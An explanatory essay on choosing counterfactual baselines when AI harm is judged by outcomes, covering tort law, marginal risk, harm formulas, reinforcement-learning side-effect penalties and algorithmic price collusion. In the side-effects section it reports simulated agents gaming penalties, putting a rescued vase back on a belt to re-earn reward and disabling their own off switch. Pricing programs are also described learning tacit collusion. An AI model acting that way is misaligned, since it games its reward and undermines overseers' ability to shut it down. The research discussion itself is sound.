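# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when AI harm is judged by outcomes alone

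## Why judging by outcomes requires a comparison

A counterfactual baseline is the situation that a court, regulator or researcher compares with actual results to judge how much harm an action or product did. It is called counterfactual because it is usually a situation that never occurred, such as a market without the cartel or an injured person's life without the injury. Economists use these baselines to calculate how much a cartel's customers overpaid. Courts use them to decide whether a defendant caused a loss, and AI companies use them to test whether a new model makes a dangerous task easier than it already was.

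The choice of baseline matters most under outcome-based accountability, which means holding someone answerable for results, whatever they intended and however careful they were.

### Intent, carelessness and results

Lawyers have sorted the grounds of liability this way for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the jurists Oliver Wendell Holmes and Frederick Pollock divided private wrongs into those that require intention, those that require negligence, and those that carry strict liability.

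Negligence has little to do with the defendant's state of mind. In the leading case, a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court believed he had done his best but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better. Strict liability doesn't even require a lack of care. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts a driver, who has a duty not to injure people carelessly, with someone blasting with dynamite, who has a duty not to injure them "full stop".

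Under all of these rules, the injured party must normally show that the defendant caused the injury, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. But a careful driver can win a negligence case without anyone making that comparison. Under a results-only rule, being careful is not a defense. The comparison determines both whether the defendant is liable and for how much, so an error in the baseline leads directly to an error in the verdict.

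### Why AI pushes towards judging results

Rules that require intent don't cover harm that no one intended. Competition law shows this problem most clearly, because pricing software can arrive at high prices that no one planned. Kuenzler (2025), in *Personalized Competition Law*, describes firms that let a program set their prices and instruct it only to maximise profit. Such programs can learn to coordinate with one another even though the firms never communicated, agreed or meant to coordinate. Customers pay more, but an authority that has to prove anticompetitive conduct as well as harm to consumers may find no such conduct.

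Kuenzler presents the choice as a dilemma. Lawmakers could prohibit the software because of the outcomes it leads to, but they would have to stop assuming that firms are rational, profit-maximising actors. Courts could instead presume the software lawful and condemn some of its results, but would have to give up the tests that tie a violation to conduct.

Under the assumption of rationality, a firm does not break the law by doing something that would be profitable even if it did not weaken competition. This protects a good deal of ordinary business, such as two petrol stations raising their prices on the day crude oil goes up. Kuenzler worries that liability for outcomes alone would force firms to ignore profit and act against their own motives, and that regulators would struggle to say which software they were banning. Kuenzler leans towards a test of awareness, under which a firm would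 answer for conduct that it knew, or should have known, makes collusion or exclusion easier. This test brings back a mental element, and Kuenzler concedes that the resulting liability would be slim.

The dynamite case suggests a partial reply. A court can make a firm that blasts rock pay for broken windows without finding that the blasting was irrational. The firm can then weigh that cost against its profits. Authorities could likewise charge firms for excessive prices, but Iacobucci (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Anticompetitive Counterfactuals, and Antitrust Law*, points out that this amounts to price regulation, since nobody can punish a price for being above the competitive level without knowing that level. Iacobucci doubts that governments could do this well today, though AI tools of their own might make it feasible. So a rule that doesn't require proof of an agreement needs a defensible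 baseline instead.

Tort scholars disagree about how far liability for AI harm should depend on intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that liability that depends on intention might immunise the use of AI. In defamation, for example, an American public figure who sues for libel must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but a language model that invents a criminal record has no such state of mind. They want courts to ascribe intentions to AI programs where necessary and to hold the companies behind them to objective standards, mostly reasonable care and sometimes strict liability. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) keep intent in a different way, by listing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

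Reasonable care has its own weakness, because a defendant is generally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers of autonomous AI agents to argue that the exact path to an injury was too novel or complex to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Because of such difficulties, some scholars favour strict or product liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes their work but keeps fault-based liability for cases in which a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned something together. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products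 run.

Someone can usually trace an AI system's harm to a company's failure in design, testing, warning or supervision, so true gaps in accountability are probably rare (Petrin 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*). Petrin finds two: harm that was unforeseeable despite reasonable care, and offences that require a specific intent or knowledge that nobody had. The case for judging results alone is therefore stronger for pricing, where lawful and harmful conduct can look identical from outside, than for most physical injuries.

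### Harm as a difference

Suppose that a health service replaces the nurses on its telephone advice line with an AI system. In the first year 10,000 people call, and 40 of them suffer serious injury after bad advice. Everyone accepts the figure of 40. To say how much harm the system did, someone has to subtract from it the number of injuries in a comparison world:

harm = actual injuries − injuries in the baseline

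The invented figures below give four possible baselines for the same 10,000 callers.

| Comparison world | Injuries there | Harm done by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| No advice line at all | 90 | −50 (a benefit) |
| The nurses as they worked last year | 50 | −10 (a benefit) |
| A rival company's AI system | 40 | 0 |
| Nurses who follow the protocol on every call | 30 | +10 (a harm) |

The company will prefer last year's nurses as the baseline, a claimant's lawyer will prefer the careful nurses, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. More data could make any number in the middle column more accurate, but it could not show which row is right, because that depends on what the health service owed its callers.

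A poorly chosen baseline can also make a bad result count as harmless. Iacobucci gives an example involving mergers. If pricing software will bring a market to monopoly prices whether or not two firms merge, then blocking the merger would not lower prices, so the merger does no harm through prices. Customers still pay the monopoly price, and whether anyone is held responsible for it depends on a different comparison, with a market where the software did not produce that price.

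The main candidates for a baseline, in AI and in the older fields, are these:

- The situation before the system arrived is often the easiest to look up, but comparing with it credits or blames the system for everything else that changed in the meantime.
- A world without AI leaves out the technology altogether, for rivals and criminals as well as for the company under judgment.
- A competitive market supplies the price that sellers would have charged if each had tried to win customers from the others.
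- An average or careful human does the same task, and the two can differ as much as the two sets of nurses in the table.
- An earlier model, usually the developer's own, shows what the newest version adds.
- A rival's model shows what people could get elsewhere if the developer held its own back.
- The best feasible alternative is the best result that anybody could have achieved with the means at hand, including means that nobody used.

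AI developers have not settled on a single comparison. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Readers often cannot tell which comparison a company has made. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent on whether they use a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern models and might be fixed at the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models that anyone can download, recommended comparing each release with existing tools and models, and criticized most evaluations for still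 not doing so systematically.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The advice line had already injured people, but much of the argument about AI concerns harm that may still come. For future harm, the same subtraction applies to probabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. If the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.5% without a model and 2% with it, the absolute risk is 2% and the marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points.

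Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little record from which to estimate their total probability, whereas a tester can give a task to people with and without a model and compare how they do. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar point about AI systems that replace an existing process. They note that the true outcomes needed for an absolute measurement may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a full estimate, in which analysts write out a scenario step by step, estimate each step for a world without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimate what the models add. The method fits less well where an AI system escapes human control, because no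 such event can occur in a world without AI.

Marginal risk alone doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable, since it is also half a percentage point when the chance of harm rises from 10% to 10.5%. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept gives developers a way to justify risks that are unacceptable in total.

An absolute limit on risk avoids the need to subtract a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Neither nuclear figure could have been found by measuring a reactor, so someone had to decide how much danger the public should bear. An absolute limit also requires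 an estimate of the total risk, which AI developers find harder to produce than any other quantity. Most of them instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must have extra safeguards.

Established industries use comparisons as well as absolute limits. European transport regulators, for example, apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

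### Why nobody can observe the comparison world

Statisticians write the problem down with two potential outcomes for each person. For caller *i*, let Y(1) be what happens if the AI system answers and Y(0) what happens if a nurse does. The effect of the system on that caller is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The other is the counterfactual outcome, so *Causal Inference* (2017) treats its whole subject as a problem of missing data. More careful record-keeping would not help, because the same caller cannot both speak to the nurse and not speak to the nurse. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) therefore calls the obstacle logical and not merely statistical.

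Researchers estimate what would have happened in the comparison world by using a control group, which consists of people, firms or places not exposed to the AI system. If the health service sends callers to the system or to a nurse at random, the two groups should be alike on average, and the difference between their injury rates estimates the average effect. Chance can also affect this difference. If each group has 10,000 callers, with 40 injuries in one and 50 in the other, the gap of ten is about the size that chance alone commonly produces.

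Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not show whether the system injured people whom the nurses would have kept safe, which matters to those people. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 callers, 40 would be injured with the system and 50 with the nurses. Perhaps all 40 would have been injured with the nurses too, in which case the system spared ten people and injured nobody who would otherwise have been well. Or perhaps the two groups do not overlap at all, and the system spared 50 people and injured 40 who would otherwise have been well. A randomised trial would give the same result in both cases. Laudy (2026) explains in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* that the average effect depends only on how each option performs separately, while the chance that a treatment harms a given person depends on how that person's two outcomes are related, which no one can observe.

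Researchers often can't assign people at random, so they need stronger assumptions. They may compare a region that adopted a system with one that did not, assuming the two would otherwise have changed in parallel. Laudy proposes using a computer model to simulate each person under both conditions. An analyst can compare the simulation of the condition a person experienced with what actually happened, and a good match makes the simulation of the other condition more credible. Relying on that match still requires an assumption, which is safer when the two conditions are similar, such as two doses of one drug, than when they differ as much as a drug and an operation.

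## Specifying the comparison world: who acts differently, from when, and who is counted

Even with a perfect simulator of the comparison world, someone would have to specify what happens in place of the conduct under judgment, when the two worlds diverge, and whose gains and losses count. A court or regulator faces these choices when it judges an AI system by its results. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked through the same choices with examples about golf clubs, vases and sick patients.

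### The comparative account and the default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

The definition does not specify what the actor does instead. A doctor who does not prescribe one drug might prescribe another, give a placebo or go home. Richens and colleagues therefore add a default action, which the actor takes in the comparison world in place of the action under judgment. The natural default is a placebo when measuring the harm from a medicine, and standard clinical practice when assessing a complaint of medical negligence. They give no general rule for choosing the default. The investigator must choose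 it, just as someone running a drug trial must decide what the control group receives.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for the side effects of AI agents' actions. It fixes the default in the contract, so the operator cannot wait to see the charge and then choose the default that makes it smallest.

### The harm formula

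Suppose that someone took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. Richens and colleagues define the harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have followed the default action.

- ā is the default action, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have had for the same person.
- P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given everything known about the case. That includes the actual outcome, which is evidence about the person.
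- U is the person's welfare, so U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y) is how far she fell short of what the default would have given her.
- max{0, …} puts zero wherever she would have been no better off under the default, so that a possible gain cannot cancel a possible loss.

Swapping the two welfare terms gives the benefit. To judge an action in advance, an investigator averages the harm and benefit over its possible outcomes. Expected benefit minus expected harm then equals the action's expected welfare minus the default's.

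Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. A patient given treatment 1 dies only if the treatment has no effect and the disease is fatal, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

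Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 does so when an allergic patient would have recovered untreated, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For every 100 patients, the expected results are:

| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Saved by the treatment (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
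| Killed by it, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

The figure of ten is correct only if the allergy is equally common among patients who would have lived untreated and those who would have died. By this measure, the harm from treatment 2 would be 20 if only the first group had the allergy and zero if only the second group did. The recovery rate would be 80% in all three cases, so a trial that recorded only recoveries and deaths could not distinguish them.

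### A default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out a weakness of default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and a very rare reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness did. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took that action, even though the medicine plainly harmed the patient.

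Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of welfare. An action harms a person if she ends up below that level and the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation is broader than asking what would have happened otherwise, because it also covers injuries that a second cause would have produced anyway. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add an amount:

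harm = min(default welfare, welfare under the alternative) − actual welfare

They use the alternative that gives the largest figure, and count a negative result as zero. Because they take the smaller of the two welfare levels, nobody counts as harmed for missing something that no available action could have provided. In their example, a diner's bill is $100 and custom calls for a $20 tip, payable only in cash. If she has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does not harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4, measured from the $5 she could have left rather than the customary $20.

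Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be morally right. Someone asking whether the medicine hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines required. This answers the objection, but it means one event can need different defaults for different questions.

The two accounts give different figures for the same two treatments, each of which leaves 20 of every 100 patients dead. Beckers and colleagues set the default welfare at being cured, since effective treatments exist, and compare each treatment with every alternative. By this measure, treatment 2 harms all 20 patients who die after taking it. Treatment 1 harms 16, because treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20 who die after taking treatment 1. Treatment 1 is still less harmful than treatment 2, but it no longer counts as harmless.

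Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so looks better than one that uses treatment 2. That follows only if the hospital cares only about minimising harm. Richens and colleagues instead multiply the expected harm by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from expected welfare. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better as long as λ is below 3.

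Richens and colleagues, however, argue that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful to them. Counting the 16 as harmed makes most sense if a doctor could have told beforehand which patients needed treatment 2. If nobody could, it means judging the doctor by a standard that requires hindsight.

Whoever lists the alternatives also influences the result. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car on a highway in eight seconds. Its design allows a driver ten seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures its driver, Bob. They set Bob's welfare at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing, and the fence was the better one. Bob adds a third option, alerting him,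 and believes he would then have swerved around the stationary car unhurt.

The harm to Bob is zero if the default action is doing nothing, but 0.5 if the default is alerting him and he is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues find harm whether the list of options is the manufacturer's or Bob's, because they take being uninjured as the default welfare. But the only alternative on the manufacturer's list was worse, so the company has a justification, which it loses if Bob's option was really available.

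### Failing to help

On the comparative account, any failure to benefit someone can count as harming them. In a standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

Both formal accounts avoid this result through their choice of default. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action, and Beckers and colleagues set the default welfare at having no clubs. Under both accounts, the verdict reverses when the facts change. If a customer has already paid for the clubs, a shop assistant who keeps them does harm. If Robin is a professional golfer's caddy and has received new clubs every season, he can reasonably expect them again, so withholding them harms him. Beckers and colleagues also think that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the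 United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

The same reasoning applies to the treatment example. If the default is to do nothing, a bystander with no duty of care does no harm by walking past. A doctor who also does nothing, but whose guidelines require treatment 1, does an expected harm of 30 deaths per 100 patients. The difference comes entirely from what each owed the patient. A company that offers a medical AI system to the public therefore cannot tell from the patient's outcome alone whether the system's silence about a symptom was harmful.

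Measuring harm against a default level of welfare causes problems when two people affect the same victim. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve robs Bob, and that she would not have dared if Alice had given him a golf club. Alice had no duty to give him one and knew nothing about Eve. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be above Bob's welfare after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because she left him below the default when she could have prevented it. Investigators could avoid this result by setting a separate default for each person's conduct, but that would be much like choosing a default action again.

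### What would have happened and what ought to have happened

A default can itself be wrongful. Suppose a bank's loan officers have for years wrongly refused 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. The bank replaces them with an AI system, which refuses 80 of the 100 people the officers would have refused and approves everyone else. The system harms nobody and helps 20 people if the baseline is what the officers would have done, but it harms 80 if the baseline is what the bank owes its applicants.

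Neither formal account prevents this. The default action could be the officers' habit or the correct decision. The default welfare could be the loan the applicants were entitled to, or what such applicants used to get, in which case the 80 lost nothing. In both accounts, the verdict depends on whether the investigator bases the default on custom or entitlement.

What would have happened is a question of fact, though nobody can observe the answer. Using it as the baseline separates the difference a system made from problems it failed to solve, but it also makes a system look better the worse the old practice was. Using what ought to have happened removes that advantage, but it can condemn a system that left nobody worse off than before, as at the bank. Reporting both figures shows readers how much of the verdict depends on the duty.

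If the baseline is what ought to have happened, the evaluator must also decide whose conduct to correct. If a credit agency sends a bank false records, the bank might reject some qualified applicants even if it behaved perfectly. A baseline that corrects only the bank's conduct still includes those rejections, so the bank isn't held responsible for the agency's mistakes.

Other people may also act differently in the comparison world. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for that care gives the total effect of assigning the treatment, including the loss of the care, while holding the care constant gives the direct effect of the drug. Similarly, a hospital could have hired extra staff if it had not had an AI system. Leaving those staff out of the comparison world makes the system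 look more useful than it was.

### When the two worlds part

AI systems often act for months or years, so an investigator must also choose when the comparison world branches off. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, met this problem while trying to prevent side effects. A robot that earns a reward only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty:

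total reward = task reward − β × distance between the actual state and the baseline state

The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the distance usually measures how many options the robot's actions have closed off. Because the program learns to make the penalty small, its behaviour shows what a given baseline encourages.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when someone switched the system on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The program earned its reward by reaching a certain square, which took equally long whether or not it touched the sushi. With two of the three distance measures tested, it took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish could never return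 to its starting state. A company judged against conditions on launch day has a similar reason to obstruct changes that other people make.

A baseline of inaction from the start avoids this problem. It is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted, so the customer eats the sushi in both worlds. But a second test exposed another bad incentive. The program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the program, the vase would have fallen and broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the program rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

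To keep agents from undoing good results in this way, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline removed the incentive to undo good results under every version of the penalty they tried.

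Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. A vase that the program has just placed on the belt is still intact at the next step, so the comparison has to run both worlds forward to find the damage. Even then, the program may have no reason to repair its own mistakes. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a program leaves a house door open and the wind knocks over a vase inside. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that the program is penalized once, when it opens the door, and that closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* therefore recommends running the baseline from the start, but this brings back the incentive to undo good results. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline encourages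 closing the door while discouraging returning the vase to the belt.

Doing nothing may not be a safe baseline either. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a program judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better default, but find such defaults hard to define for every task. Another option is to compare a system with one that always hands the decision to a human, an idea that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy.

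The choice of starting point matters just as much for a system in public use. Suppose the AI advice line from the previous section is in its third year and its callers have become older and sicker. There are now 55 serious injuries per 10,000 callers. The rate was 50 in the nurses' last year and would have risen to 60 by now if they had stayed. But the health service has dismissed them, so switching the system off today would leave callers without advice and raise the rate to 100.

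| Baseline | Comparison world | Injuries there | Harm done by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The nurses in their last year | 50 | +5 (a harm) |
| Inaction from the start | The nurses, had they stayed | 60 | −5 (a benefit) |
| Stepwise inaction | No advice from today | 100 | −45 (a benefit) |

The last row shows a large benefit because the service dismissed the nurses when it adopted the system. That row is useful for deciding whether to switch the system off tomorrow, but it is a poor guide to whether adopting the system did harm. A company judged by this comparison could improve its score by making itself harder to replace.

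### Net and gross harm

Suppose a driving system replaces human drivers in a city. In its first year it saves ten passengers from serious injury and seriously injures four pedestrians whom human drivers would not have hit. Gross harm counts only the four people made worse off, while net harm subtracts the ten made better off.

| People counted | Saved | Injured | Gross harm | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
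| Passengers only | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Everyone | 10 | 4 | 4 | −6 |

A company that studies only its customers will therefore find no harm of either kind.

Net harm is easier to measure, because it requires only the total number of injuries in each world. But as with the advice line, the same totals can result from very different numbers of people saved and injured. To measure gross harm, an investigator needs evidence about individual crashes or a model of what caused them.

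The same difficulty affects the training of AI systems. Richens and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, any training objective based only on actual outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer cannot learn from a system's behaviour alone how much harm the system's internal model predicts its decisions will cause.

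Judging by net harm alone permits acts that almost everyone would reject. Beckers and colleagues use the familiar case of a hospital that could kidnap a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients, for a net gain of four lives. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by and leaving him alone harms nobody.

Judging by gross harm alone is too strict, since it would ban the driving system and leave ten more passengers injured each year. It also leaves out changes that are not losses. In one experiment, Krakovna and colleagues gave a program the chance to disable its own off switch. The program would have shut down in the inaction baseline, so disabling the switch gave it more options, and a penalty that counted only lost options did not prevent this. Penalties that counted every change did, but they can also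 discourage improvements.

A compromise is to give harm extra weight, which Richens and colleagues call λ. The driving system then scores 10 − 4 × (1 + λ), which is 6 if harms and benefits count equally (λ = 0), 2 if λ is 1, and −2 if λ is 2. In practice, weighting harm more heavily need not reduce the benefit much. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

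Neither total shows who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, one at random and the other only within a particular group, such as poor African Americans. They propose adding a penalty when the average harm in a group named in advance exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. For example, if all 1,000 victims came from a district of 5,000 people, the average harm there would be 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the whole population. The analyst still has to choose the groups, the permitted gap and the size of the penalty.

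The gross figure is usually the relevant one for compensation, because each of the four pedestrians is worse off than they would have been with a human driver, and none of them benefits from the ten passengers' escape.

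## Estimating the price that competition would have set

When customers pay too much, their compensation depends on the overcharge, which is the price they paid minus the price that competition would have set. Receipts show the price they paid, but economists have to estimate the competitive price because nobody paid it.

### Five ways to estimate an overcharge

Suppose that all the landlords in Northtown, an invented town, began using the same rent-setting program in 2022. The average monthly rent rose from $1,500 in 2021 to $1,650 in 2023. In Southtown, a similar town where no landlord used the program, it rose from $1,400 to $1,480. An economist could estimate Northtown's competitive rent for 2023 in any of these ways:

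- A before-and-after comparison uses Northtown's own rent from 2021, ignoring later changes in such things as wages and the number of flats.
- A comparison market is a similar place without the suspect conduct, so Southtown's rent in 2023 becomes the estimate. But Southtown was already $100 cheaper before the program arrived.
- Difference-in-differences combines these two methods. It starts from Northtown's old rent and adds the change in Southtown.
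- Cost plus a normal margin starts from the cost of providing a flat, say $1,280 a month, and adds the profit that landlords earn where they compete, say $280. Experts can argue about both numbers, and firms that face little competition may let their costs grow.
- A simulation uses a model of how each landlord would set rents independently. It needs the cost of a flat and the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1% (ignoring the minus sign that economists attach).

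In the usual model, a landlord who cares only about his own profit chooses the rent at which

(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

With a cost of $1,280 and an elasticity of 5, that rent is $1,600, because the margin of $320 is a fifth of it.

| Method | Competitive rent | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | $1,500 | $150 |
| Comparison market | $1,480 | $170 |
| Difference-in-differences | $1,580 | $70 |
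| Cost plus a normal margin | $1,560 | $90 |
| Simulation | $1,600 | $50 |

The difference-in-differences figure comes from subtracting one change from the other:

overcharge = (1,650 − 1,500) − (1,480 − 1,400) = 150 − 80 = $70

This assumes that Northtown's rents would have risen by the same $80 without the program. If they would instead have risen by the same percentage as Southtown's, 5.7%, the competitive rent is $1,586 and the overcharge falls to $64. An economist can check whether rents in the two towns changed by similar dollar amounts or similar percentages in earlier years. A good match makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove that the pattern would have continued.

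### Contaminated comparisons and the cellophane fallacy

Difference-in-differences also fails if the program affects the comparison market. Suppose high rents drive some tenants from Northtown to Southtown, which adds $30 to Southtown's rents. Without the program, Southtown's rents would have risen by only $50, so Northtown's would have reached $1,550. The true overcharge is $100, not $70. Southtown's tenants also pay $30 too much, and the calculation omits their loss. A more distant town would be less affected, but it would probably also resemble Northtown less.

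The old price can be just as misleading. In 1956, the US Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane, although it made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold there. The court reasoned that buyers could easily switch to other wrapping materials. Critics replied that a monopolist raises its price until customers start to switch, so their readiness to switch at the current price doesn't show that the price is competitive. Economists call the court's mistake the cellophane fallacy.

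In an overcharge case, the same mistake means treating an already inflated price as competitive. If Northtown's landlords were fixing rents by telephone in 2021, and this added $60, the competitive rent in 2023 was $1,520 and tenants overpaid by $130 because landlords weren't competing. The figure of $70 still measures how much the program added to rents under the old arrangement.

### Measuring collusion in a simulated market

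Economists can avoid most of these problems by simulating a market in which they know every cost and every customer's preferences. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. In their basic set-up, two identical sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time and could base each price on earlier ones. The programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

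Their profit index places the sellers' profit on a scale:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns in the one-shot equilibrium, where the sellers meet only once and neither could gain by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what it earns if the sellers maximise their combined profit. The index measures where a seller's profit falls between these two benchmarks, with 0 meaning competition and 1 meaning full collusion. If competitive profit is $100, monopoly profit is $150 and a seller earns $140, the index is 0.8. If an analyst wrongly put competitive profit at $130, the index would be 0.5.

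Calvano and colleagues found that the programs usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the one-shot equilibrium. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a time, then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four. The programs often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take far too long in many real markets, but prices began to rise much earlier.

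These economists argue that a high price alone does not show collusion. They point to earlier simulations in which programs with no memory raised prices even more than programs that could remember. A program without memory cannot punish a price cut, so its high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn what was profitable. Under a rule that judges only results, however, the customer has overpaid whether the cause was collusion or a failure to learn.

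### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. So they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns typical of software, and found that most occurred around 2017.

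A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison with other stations. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a chain headquarters' decision to adopt the software to predict whether its stations would, since headquarters is less likely to respond to conditions around a single station.

The most informative comparison was between stations with and without a local competitor. Software that only forecast demand better should raise margins at both, but Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with competitors. They reported in a 2020 working paper that, in markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did.

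This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. But the comparison is with the same kind of market before both stations adopted it, when the two neighbouring stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price. The 28% is therefore the increase associated with adoption, and the full overcharge could be larger.

### Two estimates for rent-setting software

American landlords adopted pricing software earlier and on a large scale. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents, and in 2017 it bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses data on rents and occupancy rates for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software.

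The first analysis used difference-in-differences to compare landlords who used the pricing software with non-users in the same city and price range. During the recession of 2008–2010, users charged lower rents than non-users and filled more flats. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and filled fewer. Someone who studied only the recession would have concluded that the software saved tenants money.

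Part of the explanation is that the software responds faster to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' margins were 49% above their most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. Non-users' rents were therefore a poor estimate of competitive rents, even if users' rents had no effect on them.

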